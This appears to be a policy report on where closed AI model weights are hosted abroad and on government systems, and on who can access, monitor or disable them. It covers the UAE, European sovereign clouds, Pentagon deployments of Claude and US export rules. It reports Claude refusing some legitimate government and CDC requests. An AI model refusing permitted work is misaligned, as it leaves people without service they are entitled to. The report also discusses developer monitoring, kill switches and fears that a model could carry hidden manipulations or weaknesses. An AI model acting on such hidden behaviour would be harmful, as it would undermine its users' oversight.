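The location of the chips is also unclear, because OpenAI does not name the building. The service began in August, two months before the reports that the first phase of Stargate was nearly finished, so the first queries may well have run in Microsoft's data centres or in an early part of the Stargate site. The location affects the risk because Microsoft runs its own data centres, while G42 is building the Stargate site.

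Logs are a smaller problem than they would be on a government's own servers, because OpenAI keeps fewer of them. It normally stores developers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. A developer who chooses any region outside the United States must first get approval for controls that keep this content out of the abuse logs, and the UAE requires a further approval. OpenAI can log this content again for particular customers when it needs to investigate severe risks. Even without those logs, the GPU machines may store the model's intermediate calculations, encrypted, for up to 24 hours to save work on repeated prompts. A host state that seized a running machine would want these calculations as well as the weights.

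### OpenAI's security promises, one by one

In May 2025, a few days before it announced the UAE deal, OpenAI published a short paper called *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*. Its three promises all concern the safety of OpenAI's models. The paper does not discuss users' prompts and files or mention the UAE.

OpenAI's first promise is layered security that grows stronger as models become more capable. The layers include "hardware-backed security, zero-trust architecture, and strong cryptographic safeguards". Zero trust means that the system checks every access request, even from a machine already inside the network. That would help against an Emirati agent who connected a laptop to the network. OpenAI could also keep the master key to the encrypted disks in the United States and refuse to release it if something looked wrong. The paper doesn't disclose where the keys are, who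 checks the chips' attestation or which of RAND's security levels OpenAI aims for. It mentions threats from physical access, insiders and the supply chain, but not from a government that controls all three. These omissions matter most while a server is running, because chips in the UAE must then be able to use the weights.

OpenAI's most specific promise is that no person or organisation will get access to its systems, intellectual property or models "without our direct approval", and that it will monitor anyone who has access. At a Tier 3 site the host state often decides who gets a clearance, so a veto for the developer is a real gain. OpenAI could, for example, refuse a technician proposed by G42 if it distrusted him.

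But OpenAI's veto covers access to its systems, and people such as electricians, cooling engineers and guards can get near the machines without that access. The paper doesn't state whether OpenAI must approve them too. Approval also doesn't protect an engineer in Abu Dhabi from official pressure afterwards, because OpenAI can make promises about its own staffing decisions but can't bind the police.

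OpenAI's last promise is to evaluate the risks of each new model before deploying it. It accepts that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments" under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it rates dangerous capabilities. This is potentially the strongest of the three promises, since a host state can't steal a model that was never deployed there. Strict reviews would explain why newer models have been slow to reach the UAE, but a shortage of chips would explain it equally well, and OpenAI hasn't given a reason.

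OpenAI also does not say who carries out the review, whether the host government's conduct counts as a risk, or whether anyone outside the company sees the result. The paper promises a review when a new model is due but not when circumstances change, so a coup, a missile strike or a change of ownership at G42 would not trigger one under the published text. Nor does OpenAI explain how it would remove a model already on site. Because the site is connected, OpenAI could presumably stop the service and erase the weights remotely, which Google cannot do on an air-gapped rack. This would work only if OpenAI acted before the host state cut the connection and kept the machines running.

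### The exposure of users in other countries

OpenAI says the site could provide computing within a radius of 2,000 miles, reaching "up to half the world's population". That area includes most of India and Pakistan, as well as Egypt, Turkey and Ethiopia. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE.

An official at Ethiopia's health ministry might ask ChatGPT about an outbreak that the government has not yet announced. Encryption protects the question as it crosses the network, but if a server in Abu Dhabi answers it, the text is readable on that server while the model processes it. Confidential computing could hide the text from the operator, but OpenAI has not said that it uses this on its UAE servers. The UAE government can order a company on its territory to hand over data, or use its influence over G42, and Ethiopia has no court there in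 which to object.

If an Ethiopian official's question went to a server in Virginia, it would be exposed to the American government. Sending it to Abu Dhabi would expose it to both the UAE and the United States, because OpenAI and Oracle remain subject to American orders. Ethiopia isn't a party to the deal between OpenAI and the UAE, and might not know that its officials' questions were going there. Even if the text were perfectly protected, an intelligence service could learn from the time, size and origin of the traffic, such as a sudden rise in queries from one health ministry.

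It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI sends any foreign traffic to the UAE. It described the 2,000-mile reach as a potential, and the inference service it sells there is for customers who choose the region. But a developer who chooses no region accepts that OpenAI may process their data anywhere. An Indian hospital can have OpenAI store its data in India, but OpenAI doesn't offer processing there and reserves the right to process the hospital's prompts elsewhere, and Abu Dhabi would be one of the nearest places.

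Customers who want to avoid the UAE can require American processing, or European processing if OpenAI approves them. Developers pay 10% more for this on eligible models released since 5 March 2026, while ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers pay nothing extra. The setting protects organisations that know about it and qualify for it. OpenAI lists no such option for an ordinary ChatGPT user in Cairo.

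### Why OpenAI and Washington wanted the deal

OpenAI says the programme is meant to support countries that would "prefer to build on democratic AI rails" and to offer an alternative to the AI that authoritarian states would export. The US government coordinated the UAE agreement, and the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States. When critics who favour a hard line on China objected on national security grounds, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the Gulf investment "hugely beneficial for the United States". G42's past explains part of the critics' worry. Reuters reported that the UAE received American chips in return for the investment and for cutting its AI ties with China. American officials thus had to trust the UAE to keep its commitments, and their main means of enforcing them is export rules, including a licence rule for the UAE from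 November 2026.

Competition with China is a good argument for selling American AI in the Gulf but a weaker one for putting the weights there, because OpenAI could have served the UAE from data centres in the United States or Europe. The local site adds compliance with Emirati data rules, access to cheap energy and capital, and closer ties between the two governments. An assessment of the site has to weigh the model's exposure against those benefits, not against everything at stake in the competition with China.

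Others object to the word "democratic". OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using it "to amass control", yet the American organisation Freedom House rates the UAE as not free. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI has answered that working with non-democratic governments can make them more liberal. That may be true, but it would take years to show, and OpenAI has published no conditions on how the Emirati state may use its models beyond its ordinary terms. The controls that keep developers' prompts out of OpenAI's abuse logs protect a ministry's secrets, but they also make it harder for OpenAI to detect a breach of those terms.

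On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42 to plan oil production with AI, according to *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026), and Abu Dhabi investment firms signed agreements that include the use of AI in public administration. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A stake would give Abu Dhabi another reason not to take the model weights, because investors lose money if the company's main asset leaks. It would also make it more expensive for OpenAI to suspend service to a government that broke the rules.

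## Sovereign clouds from Microsoft, Amazon and SAP

Google's racks and OpenAI's service in the UAE bring closed models within a foreign government's reach. Microsoft, Amazon and SAP also sell "sovereign" clouds, but some of these may not hold any closed models. If a justice ministry runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the host state gains nothing by copying the weights, because anyone can download them. Only the ministry's data is exposed, including its files, logs and any version of the model it has tuned. Two clouds with the same owner and security can therefore pose very different risks to a developer, depending on which models they run.

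### Microsoft's private cloud runs mostly open models

Microsoft sells three kinds of sovereign cloud, which Frontier's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) distinguishes by operator. Microsoft runs the public clouds in its own data centres, customers run the private clouds on their premises, and independent companies, such as Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany, run the partner clouds.

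The private form can work without any outside connection. It uses Azure Local, software that provides part of Microsoft's Azure cloud on servers at the customer's site. Azure Local's control plane, the software that creates virtual machines and enforces permissions, normally runs in a Microsoft data centre. The disconnected version runs it on site, according to *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026). Microsoft released this version worldwide in February 2026 but offered large AI models only to "qualified customers". In November, Microsoft made Foundry Local, which runs the models, generally available on Azure Local (Microsoft, 2026).

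The customer owns the hardware and decides who may work on it, although Microsoft promises to help with deployment and updates. A local company can also do the work. Phillips quotes the head of Proximus Luxembourg, a telecom company that plans to offer the disconnected version to its own customers.

Foundry Local's catalogue contains Microsoft, partner, open-weight and open-source models, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud, AI capabilities*. Customers can also bring their own models. An OpenAI model on a customer's hardware may be the open-weight gpt-oss, which Microsoft's *OpenAI's open source model gpt-oss on Azure AI Foundry* describes running on users' own machines. A ministry could therefore truthfully announce that it runs an OpenAI model offline without having any of OpenAI's proprietary technology.

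At least one closed model is available on disconnected Azure Local. In July 2026 Microsoft and the French developer Mistral extended two of Mistral's models to such sites. Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, notes that Mistral Medium 3.5 is open-weight, so companies could already host it themselves, while OCR 4 is proprietary. Patience works for Futurum, an analyst firm with many technology companies as clients. He writes that vendors had generally kept proprietary models off customers' premises because they feared losing their intellectual property and worried about distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers.

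OCR 4 reads text from documents, so a thief who stole it would get a specialised tool rather than a rival to GPT-5.6. In July, Patience was still waiting to see whether OpenAI or Anthropic would offer disconnected models on Azure. Until one of them does, a theft from Microsoft's private cloud would mainly expose the customer's secrets.

In November, Microsoft made confidential virtual machines generally available on Azure Local for certain AMD processors, with an Intel version in preview. They provide some of the protection a closed model would need, but Microsoft described this protection only for the main processors. Large models run mostly on AI chips, which need their own memory protection.

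### What Microsoft added in October 2026

On 20 October Microsoft announced a broad expansion of its sovereign clouds in Paris. Much of the expansion concerned the public version, where Microsoft engineers can access the machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reports that a European partner will oversee this access. Microsoft calls the oversight Data Guardian. A companion feature, Production Touch Ledger, keeps a tamper-evident record of what the engineers do.

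These controls are narrower than Microsoft's earlier language suggested. Windows Central's *Microsoft expands its Sovereign Cloud as Europe demands greater data control* reported the company's June 2025 statement that European personnel would control operations and access for all customer workloads in its European data centres. Sixteen months later, Microsoft was still introducing Data Guardian in phases. It covered only "qualifying" remote access to "in-scope" systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Expands Sovereign Cloud Capabilities, Adds EU Data Oversight* (2026). A customer would need to check that its own services were in scope.

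The expansion also included a preview feature that lets a customer move a connected Azure Local site to disconnected operation without reinstalling anything. This is useful to a ministry that fears sanctions or a cut cable, but it would be a problem for a developer that supervised its model remotely, unless the model stopped when it lost contact, as Gemini does on Google's connected servers.

### How customer-held keys work

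External key management limits what Microsoft can read more directly than any other part of its offer. It keeps the most important encryption key in hardware outside Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft made it generally available for some Azure services in October.

Suppose the ministry stores its forty-page case file in such a cloud. A typical scheme encrypts the file with a data key and the data key with a root key. The cloud stores the encrypted file and the encrypted data key, while the root key stays in a tamper-resistant module that the ministry, or a third party it trusts, operates. When an official asks for a summary, the cloud sends the encrypted data key to the module, which decrypts it and sends it back. The cloud can then decrypt the file and pass the text to the model.

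The ministry can stop all this by setting the module to refuse requests. If an American court then ordered Microsoft to hand over the file, Microsoft could supply only unreadable data. But refusing requests doesn't secure text that the cloud has already decrypted, or a summary that someone saved elsewhere without the same protection. An order that arrived while the ministry was still using the service might also require Microsoft to capture the text as the model processed it. Microsoft is adding attestation to make such capture harder.

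As on Google's racks, the customer's keys do not protect the model from the customer. A developer would need a separate key for its weights, and memory protection while the model was running.

### Amazon's European cloud and AI Factories

Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, after announcing a €7.8 billion investment. According to *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* (Whyman, 2025), a paper for the American think tank CSIS, a new German corporation led by EU citizens runs the cloud, with its own security centre and a copy of the source code in Europe. Amazon promised "zero operational control outside of EU" borders and plans to require staff to be EU citizens, not just residents.

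Amazon sells access to AI models through Bedrock, which offers closed models from Amazon and developers such as Anthropic alongside open-weight ones. The catalogue varies by region, so a model available in Amazon's ordinary Frankfurt data centres isn't necessarily available in its sovereign cloud. Only EU residents operate the machines that run any closed models Bedrock offers there.

Amazon's AI Factories, announced in December 2025, place AWS equipment in the customer's own building. Amazon compared each one to a private AWS region. The customer supplies the space and electricity, while AWS installs and runs the servers and offers Bedrock on them. Amazon said that governments could use the sites for work up to Top Secret. It promised access to leading models but did not list which ones would run on site. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon plans an "AI Zone" of up to 150,000 chips in a data centre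 belonging to Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

Developers would probably prefer an AI Factory to a disconnected Azure Local site, because Amazon's employees would handle their models. But the customer still controls access to the building and its power supply, and at a Saudi site the customer could be a state-owned company.

### OpenAI for Germany and the French partner clouds

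OpenAI for Germany could give a European operator a frontier developer's closed weights. OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced the service in September 2025 and planned to launch it in 2026 for public-sector employees. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would host OpenAI's models in Germany on Microsoft's Azure technology and supply the operating staff. Most of the customers would come from the German state.

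SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips, about one twenty-fifth as many as the first phase in Abu Dhabi could hold. That suggests Delos will run models itself, since a service that only forwarded queries to OpenAI would need few AI chips. OpenAI and SAP did not say in their announcement which models Delos would run. If it ran a model such as GPT-5.6, the German operator would hold the model's weights, which are among OpenAI's most valuable assets. If it ran only gpt-oss, OpenAI would have no weights to protect there, because those are already public.

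The French partner clouds, S3NS on Google's technology and Bleu on Microsoft's, follow rules that France wrote to keep foreign governments from accessing sensitive data. France requires a certification called SecNumCloud for highly sensitive government data. The American trade office, quoted by Whyman, says the cloud provider must be at least 61% EU-owned and "immune" from non-EU laws. In July 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues described both companies as still pursuing the certification, although S3NS had announced in December 2025 that it was certified. Google and Thales have since announced a similar independently operated service in Germany.

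A SecNumCloud certificate covers the cloud's security and ownership. Neither the certificate nor a contract for Google's air-gapped racks shows that a frontier model runs on the system.

The table gives the position of each offering. The entries on keys describe the usual options, and individual contracts may differ.

| Offering | Legal owner | Operator and staff | Keys to customer data | Closed models on site | Started? |
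|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud | Customer | Customer or local partner, under the customer's staff rules | Customer | Mistral OCR 4; many others are open-weight | Yes; disconnected version since February 2026 |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German subsidiaries | AWS; EU residents, later EU citizens | AWS or customer | Depends on Bedrock's local catalogue | Yes, January 2026 |
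| AWS AI Factories | AWS supplies the equipment, the customer the building | AWS; staff rules depend on the contract | AWS or customer | Depends on Bedrock's catalogue at the site | Announced December 2025 |
| OpenAI for Germany | SAP, through Delos | Delos | Delos or customer | OpenAI models, versions unstated | Launch planned for 2026 |
| S3NS | Thales holds the majority | S3NS | S3NS or customer | Unconfirmed | Yes |
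| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Bleu | Bleu or customer | Unconfirmed | Yes |

### The dispute over American jurisdiction

In a survey by the German digital association Bitkom, 73% of companies said they were concerned about depending on American technology, up from 38% in 2024, according to PCtipp's *Microsoft erweitert sein Angebot für digitale Souveränität*. Whyman traces part of this concern to May 2025, when the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after an American sanctions order. Microsoft has said that it never suspended its services to the court itself, but that does little to reassure officials who fear being sanctioned personally.

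Critics argue that an American company can't escape American law by building in Europe. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said he couldn't, but that no such transfer had ever happened. Meinhardt and colleagues note that some critics call these offerings "sovereignty washing", because the customer controls only part of the system and still depends on the vendor for the rest.

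The vendors respond partly by citing their record. Amazon says that no request has led it to give the US government enterprise or government customers' content stored outside the United States. The US Justice Department says its policy is to ask the customer for data before asking the cloud provider. These statements are evidence that such disclosures are rare, but neither limits what a court may order, and a later administration could change the department's policy.

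The companies have also planned for a sudden cut-off. Microsoft promised in 2025 to store its source code in Switzerland and to arrange for European cloud companies to take over if it had to stop. AWS scheduled an exercise for 24 October 2026 to isolate its European cloud from its global network. These steps do less to prevent disclosure. Even if the exercise showed that the cloud can run alone for a time, Amazon would still own the German company, and an American court could still give orders to Amazon.

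Whyman argues that sovereign clouds have essentially the same technical security as ordinary ones but cost more and slow innovation, and that governments should reserve them for cases where the threat justifies it. He cites Ukraine, which dropped its data-localisation rules after the Russian invasion and moved ten petabytes of ministry, university and company data abroad because keeping it at home had become the greater danger. European officials are moving the other way. In June 2026 the European Commission published a framework that rates clouds on 48 criteria, including who operates them and which country's law applies, according to Frontier.

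Partner clouds answer the jurisdiction objection best, but not completely. SAP and Thales do business in the United States, so an American court might claim authority over them too. Partner clouds also depend on American software. If Google or Microsoft stopped supplying updates, S3NS or Bleu would be running systems that nobody outside the supplier fully understands.

### Whether local control exposes the developer's weights

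The safeguards that prevent the US government from accessing a ministry's files also weaken the developer's control over its model. If S3NS ran Gemini, for example, a French authority with a valid order could require S3NS to preserve a disk or open a server, and Google might never learn of the order if it was secret.

German police with a warrant can already enter a data centre that Amazon owns in Frankfurt, so local ownership does not create this power, but it does change who receives the order and what that company can do about it. An American provider can refuse to release a key that it holds abroad, or erase the weights remotely. A local provider that sells itself on independence from America should have no key abroad and no remote link. Amazon's promise of zero operational control from outside the EU has a similar effect, even though Amazon owns the cloud, because its engineers in Seattle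 could not delete a model from European machines they had no access to.

France and Germany would still have to act within the law, which makes their partner clouds safer for a developer than a site in Abu Dhabi. A developer could challenge an order in an independent court and rely on its property rights and contracts. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive also protects confidential business information against theft and misuse. But it preserves national rules that require companies to disclose information to public authorities, so it would not by itself block a lawful demand for the weights.

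Choosing who holds the key to the weights raises the same problem as choosing who checks a chip's attestation. If OpenAI held the key, the US government could order it to cut off Delos, but if Delos held it, OpenAI would have to rely on Delos and the German authorities to keep the weights safe.

This conflict is much milder when the developer is based in the host country. The French state already has legal power over Mistral in Paris, so installing OCR 4 at a French ministry gives the state physical access to the model but little new legal power. If a Gulf ministry installed the same model, Mistral would have to worry about a second government.

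## OpenAI and Anthropic models on the US government's classified networks

American agencies also run closed models on their own disconnected systems. The developer is then subject to the same government that holds the hardware, as Mistral is in France. This should be the easiest case for a developer to accept. It is also the best documented, because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 and both sides had to tell judges what the company could see, change or switch off after delivering its model.

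### How OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with the US national laboratories (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Together with Microsoft, it would install o1 or another of its "o-series" models, which reason through a problem before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos designs and maintains nuclear weapons, and it would share Venado with two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances.

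The Venado supercomputer spent its first year on open research in fields such as materials science. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year and that the machine was now running OpenAI's o3. The laboratory planned to use it for work including the study of how plutonium ages. The move cut off several research projects that had been using Venado, so the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons work and one for less secret science.

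OpenAI seems to have delivered the weights of o3 by hand. Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. Keating doesn't say who told him this, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentioned it in their announcements. But he visited the laboratory in January 2026 and interviewed its head of high-performance computing and several other senior staff, and nothing in the official account contradicts him. The story is credible, though it rests on one article.

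The reason for the briefcases is less clear. Keating says Venado moved to the secure network in August, three months after the delivery. If he is right, the classified network can't fully explain them. He also describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, which may have been reason enough. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its weights off any network it didn't control.

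The guards protected the weights only in transit, after which OpenAI depended on the laboratory's own security. Neither party said in its announcement who holds the encryption keys or whether the chips keep the model encrypted in memory.

It is also unclear what the laboratory does with o3 besides asking it questions. Keating writes that the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests are now training data for AI that helps check whether warheads would work, but he doesn't say whether the laboratory trained o3 or other models on them. If it fine-tuned o3 on the records, the tuned model would contain both OpenAI's trade secrets and nuclear secrets that most OpenAI employees are not allowed to see. OpenAI could not take the model back to examine it, and the laboratory could not publish it without revealing both sets of secrets.

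### What Anthropic can see and do once Claude is installed

Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, versions of Anthropic's Claude models made for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin described Claude Gov's safeguards in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts.

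Commercial Claude's three safeguards are its training, software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy that customers must accept. The training also shapes Claude Gov, but the monitoring software is much weaker there. It gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon is, in the judge's words, "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

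Anthropic went further in its brief to a federal appeals court in Washington, saying it had no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Torre News' *Anthropic issues military AI 'kill switch' warning* quotes other passages, in which Anthropic described Claude as a "static" model that does not change by itself. The company also said its staff could not log in to a government system to modify or disable the model, or make changes without the department's knowledge and approval.

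Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, since the government was accusing it of keeping too much control. Pentagon officials had first justified their action with a four-page memorandum that assumed Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on national security systems, but by August 2026 the government had abandoned that claim. Judge Lin wrote that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access", and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This is stronger evidence than a vendor's assurances, because the Pentagon had the model on its own machines and every reason to show the judge a back door if it had found one.

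Training is the one safeguard that still works without a connection, because its effects are stored in the weights. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the appeal record, Claude refused some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic developed Claude Gov partly to handle more of this work. In 2025 the commercial model also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve most of the problem. On a classified system, the department would have to accept a new version before such a fix took effect.

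### Why the Pentagon objected to a rule that Anthropic could not enforce

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI can do.

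At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. Scientific American reported that within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the military's classified networks. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after protests from the public and its own staff.

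The government's argument was about who commands the military. After one ruling in its favour, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Officials said that commanders could not rely on a model whose developer had openly built restrictions into it, but they did not accuse Anthropic of secretly tampering with Claude.

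Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and that officials had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and were still discussing its newer model, Mythos. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her finding that the risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if officials had asked.

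The appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law concerned its actions rather than its motives. PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

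The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot reach into a classified system to change Claude. The appeals court was worried about what the company builds into Claude beforehand, including in versions it hasn't delivered yet. Both can be true, because a developer loses control of each copy once it is delivered but still decides how the next one will behave. As Anthropic pointed out, the Pentagon can test a new version before accepting it, though testers can miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation.

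### What would be the same for a foreign government

A foreign ministry that ran Claude on a disconnected system like the Pentagon's would have the same protection from the developer, even if an American order like the June 2026 export directive (covered in the next section) stopped Anthropic from sending new versions. The American case also suggests that disconnection itself causes the loss of monitoring on Google's air-gapped racks, since a developer with security clearances and a friendly customer lost monitoring too.

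The Pentagon also kept the power to decide when Claude was removed. It barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products but required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. When a government removes a model, the developer has to trust it to erase the weights too, because the developer's staff can't log in and check.

Anthropic's two remaining restrictions therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. The Pentagon fought for months to remove them, even though it could probably have broken them without Anthropic noticing. That suggests it expected to honour its contracts, or at least feared that an employee would expose a breach. A government with weaker courts and no free press could sign the same terms and ignore them, so an easy negotiation with such a government should not reassure a developer that worries about misuse.

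The appeals court's worry applies even more to foreign governments. The Pentagon feared only that Anthropic might build unwelcome restrictions into Claude. A foreign ministry would also have to consider that the US government might order Anthropic to add such restrictions or a hidden weakness. No one has shown that either has happened, but a government that can't inspect how a model reaches its answers has little way to rule it out.

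### What would be different

The American deployments rely on people who have passed American security checks. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and OpenAI had cleared researchers who could advise Los Alamos on how to use o3. The developer gets some idea of what happens on the system from these people, even without technical access. A foreign ministry has no obligation to recognise an American clearance and may not want the developer's employees on site.

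Removing classified material without permission is a crime in the United States, and the searches, locked rooms and logs that keep nuclear data inside Los Alamos also make it hard to steal o3's weights, at no expense to the developer. A foreign state's secrecy law would also protect a model's weights from outsiders, but if that state's own intelligence service copied them, the law could forbid a local technician to tell the developer.

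The largest difference is how much each government would gain by secretly copying the weights. The US government already has legal power over OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how far officials may be willing to go in using it. Secret copying would give the government little that it can't try to get by law, and Anthropic could challenge it in US courts, where the company won its first ruling within three weeks. A foreign host state has no such power over an American developer's future models. If that state fears losing access, a copy of the weights is far more useful to it, and the developer might have to sue in the state's own courts.

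## US export rules on sending model weights abroad

American export law covers software and technology as well as goods, so it applies to the model weights that OpenAI and Anthropic send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a licence before they leave the country. Its rules also cover later shipments between foreign countries and transfers between users within one country. Until 2025 BIS controlled AI mainly through the chips that train and run models. It then wrote a control on model weights but announced that it would not enforce the rule. In 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter that took two models offline, and a few months later BIS abolished the control on weights.

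### The Diffusion Rule's class for model weights

The Biden administration announced its AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. In the official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. But BIS also judged that exporting advanced models raises the risk of theft, even when they go to vetted customers in allied countries with strong export controls. It therefore wanted the most advanced weights to leave the United States "only under stringent security conditions".

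The rule created an export class, 4E091, for the weights of closed models whose training took 10^26 or more operations (individual calculations). Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total. An H200 chip, the kind in Google's connected server, performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. At full speed, 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 12 days. According to a summary on Mondaq, BIS believed no existing model had crossed the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

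BIS exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models that took less computing to train than the most powerful published one. If someone released the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. The threshold would therefore have risen with the most powerful open-weight models. A company could also tune an open-weight model and keep the result secret, provided the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. Tuning a model on the justice ministry's few thousand case summaries would have taken far less computing than that.

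Developers needed a licence to send any other weights in the class anywhere in the world, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the recipient came from a favoured country. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) lists 18 of these: twelve in western Europe, plus Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A licence exception allowed companies headquartered in those countries to receive weights without an application. Because it depended on headquarters, a German company could have used it to keep weights at a site in the Gulf, but an Emirati company there could not. Of the partners that operate Google's air-gapped racks, T-Systems in Germany would have qualified and Gulf Edge in Thailand would not. BIS would probably have refused a licence to send any model above the threshold to the Singapore agencies that were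 among the first to get Gemini.

The exception also set security conditions, which remain in the online Code of Federal Regulations as eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. The weights had to stay in a facility that met three sets of requirements, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes as baseline security for chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, and standards for staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mentions FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. The regulation's wording applies the conditions to all weights sent under the exception, so a site in Berlin would have had to meet them, although the Mondaq summary suggests that they covered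 only sites outside the favoured countries.

The rule also covered some weights that never passed through the United States, because BIS claimed jurisdiction over models that foreign companies trained on chips under American export control. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, shows that this included copies modified by fine-tuning or by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. If a ministry had tuned a controlled model on its own servers, American law would have governed the tuned copy, even if it contained the ministry's secrets.

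Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so no developer ever had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it later. BIS took 18 months to do so, and the licence exception for weights was still in the published regulations in August 2026.

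### The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

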